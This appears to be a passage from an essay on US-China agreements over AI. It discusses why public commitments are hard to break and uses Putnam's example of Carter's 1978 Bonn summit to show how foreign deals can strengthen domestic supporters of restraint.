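Public commitments are also harder to break, if the public is paying attention. A president who had campaigned on a deal would be embarrassed to abandon it, and a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have could face action from regulators or lawsuits from investors. At present, a stock market fall would probably do an American president more political damage than breaking a promise to China. Breaking a promise would do Xi even less damage at home, so his promises need more support from inspections and from concessions that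 he would lose by cheating.

A deal with a foreign government can also strengthen people at home who already want restraint. Putnam's main example is a 1978 summit in Bonn, where President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level. Many of Carter's advisers wanted this but faced strong domestic opposition, and the promise helped them overcome it. Putnam thought that foreign pressure wouldn't have been enough without such allies. The employees who signed the July statement and the conservatives who want a deal with Xi could play a similar part in Washington. It is harder to tell who would do so in Beijing, but the most likely candidates are officials who fear that AI will weaken the party's control.
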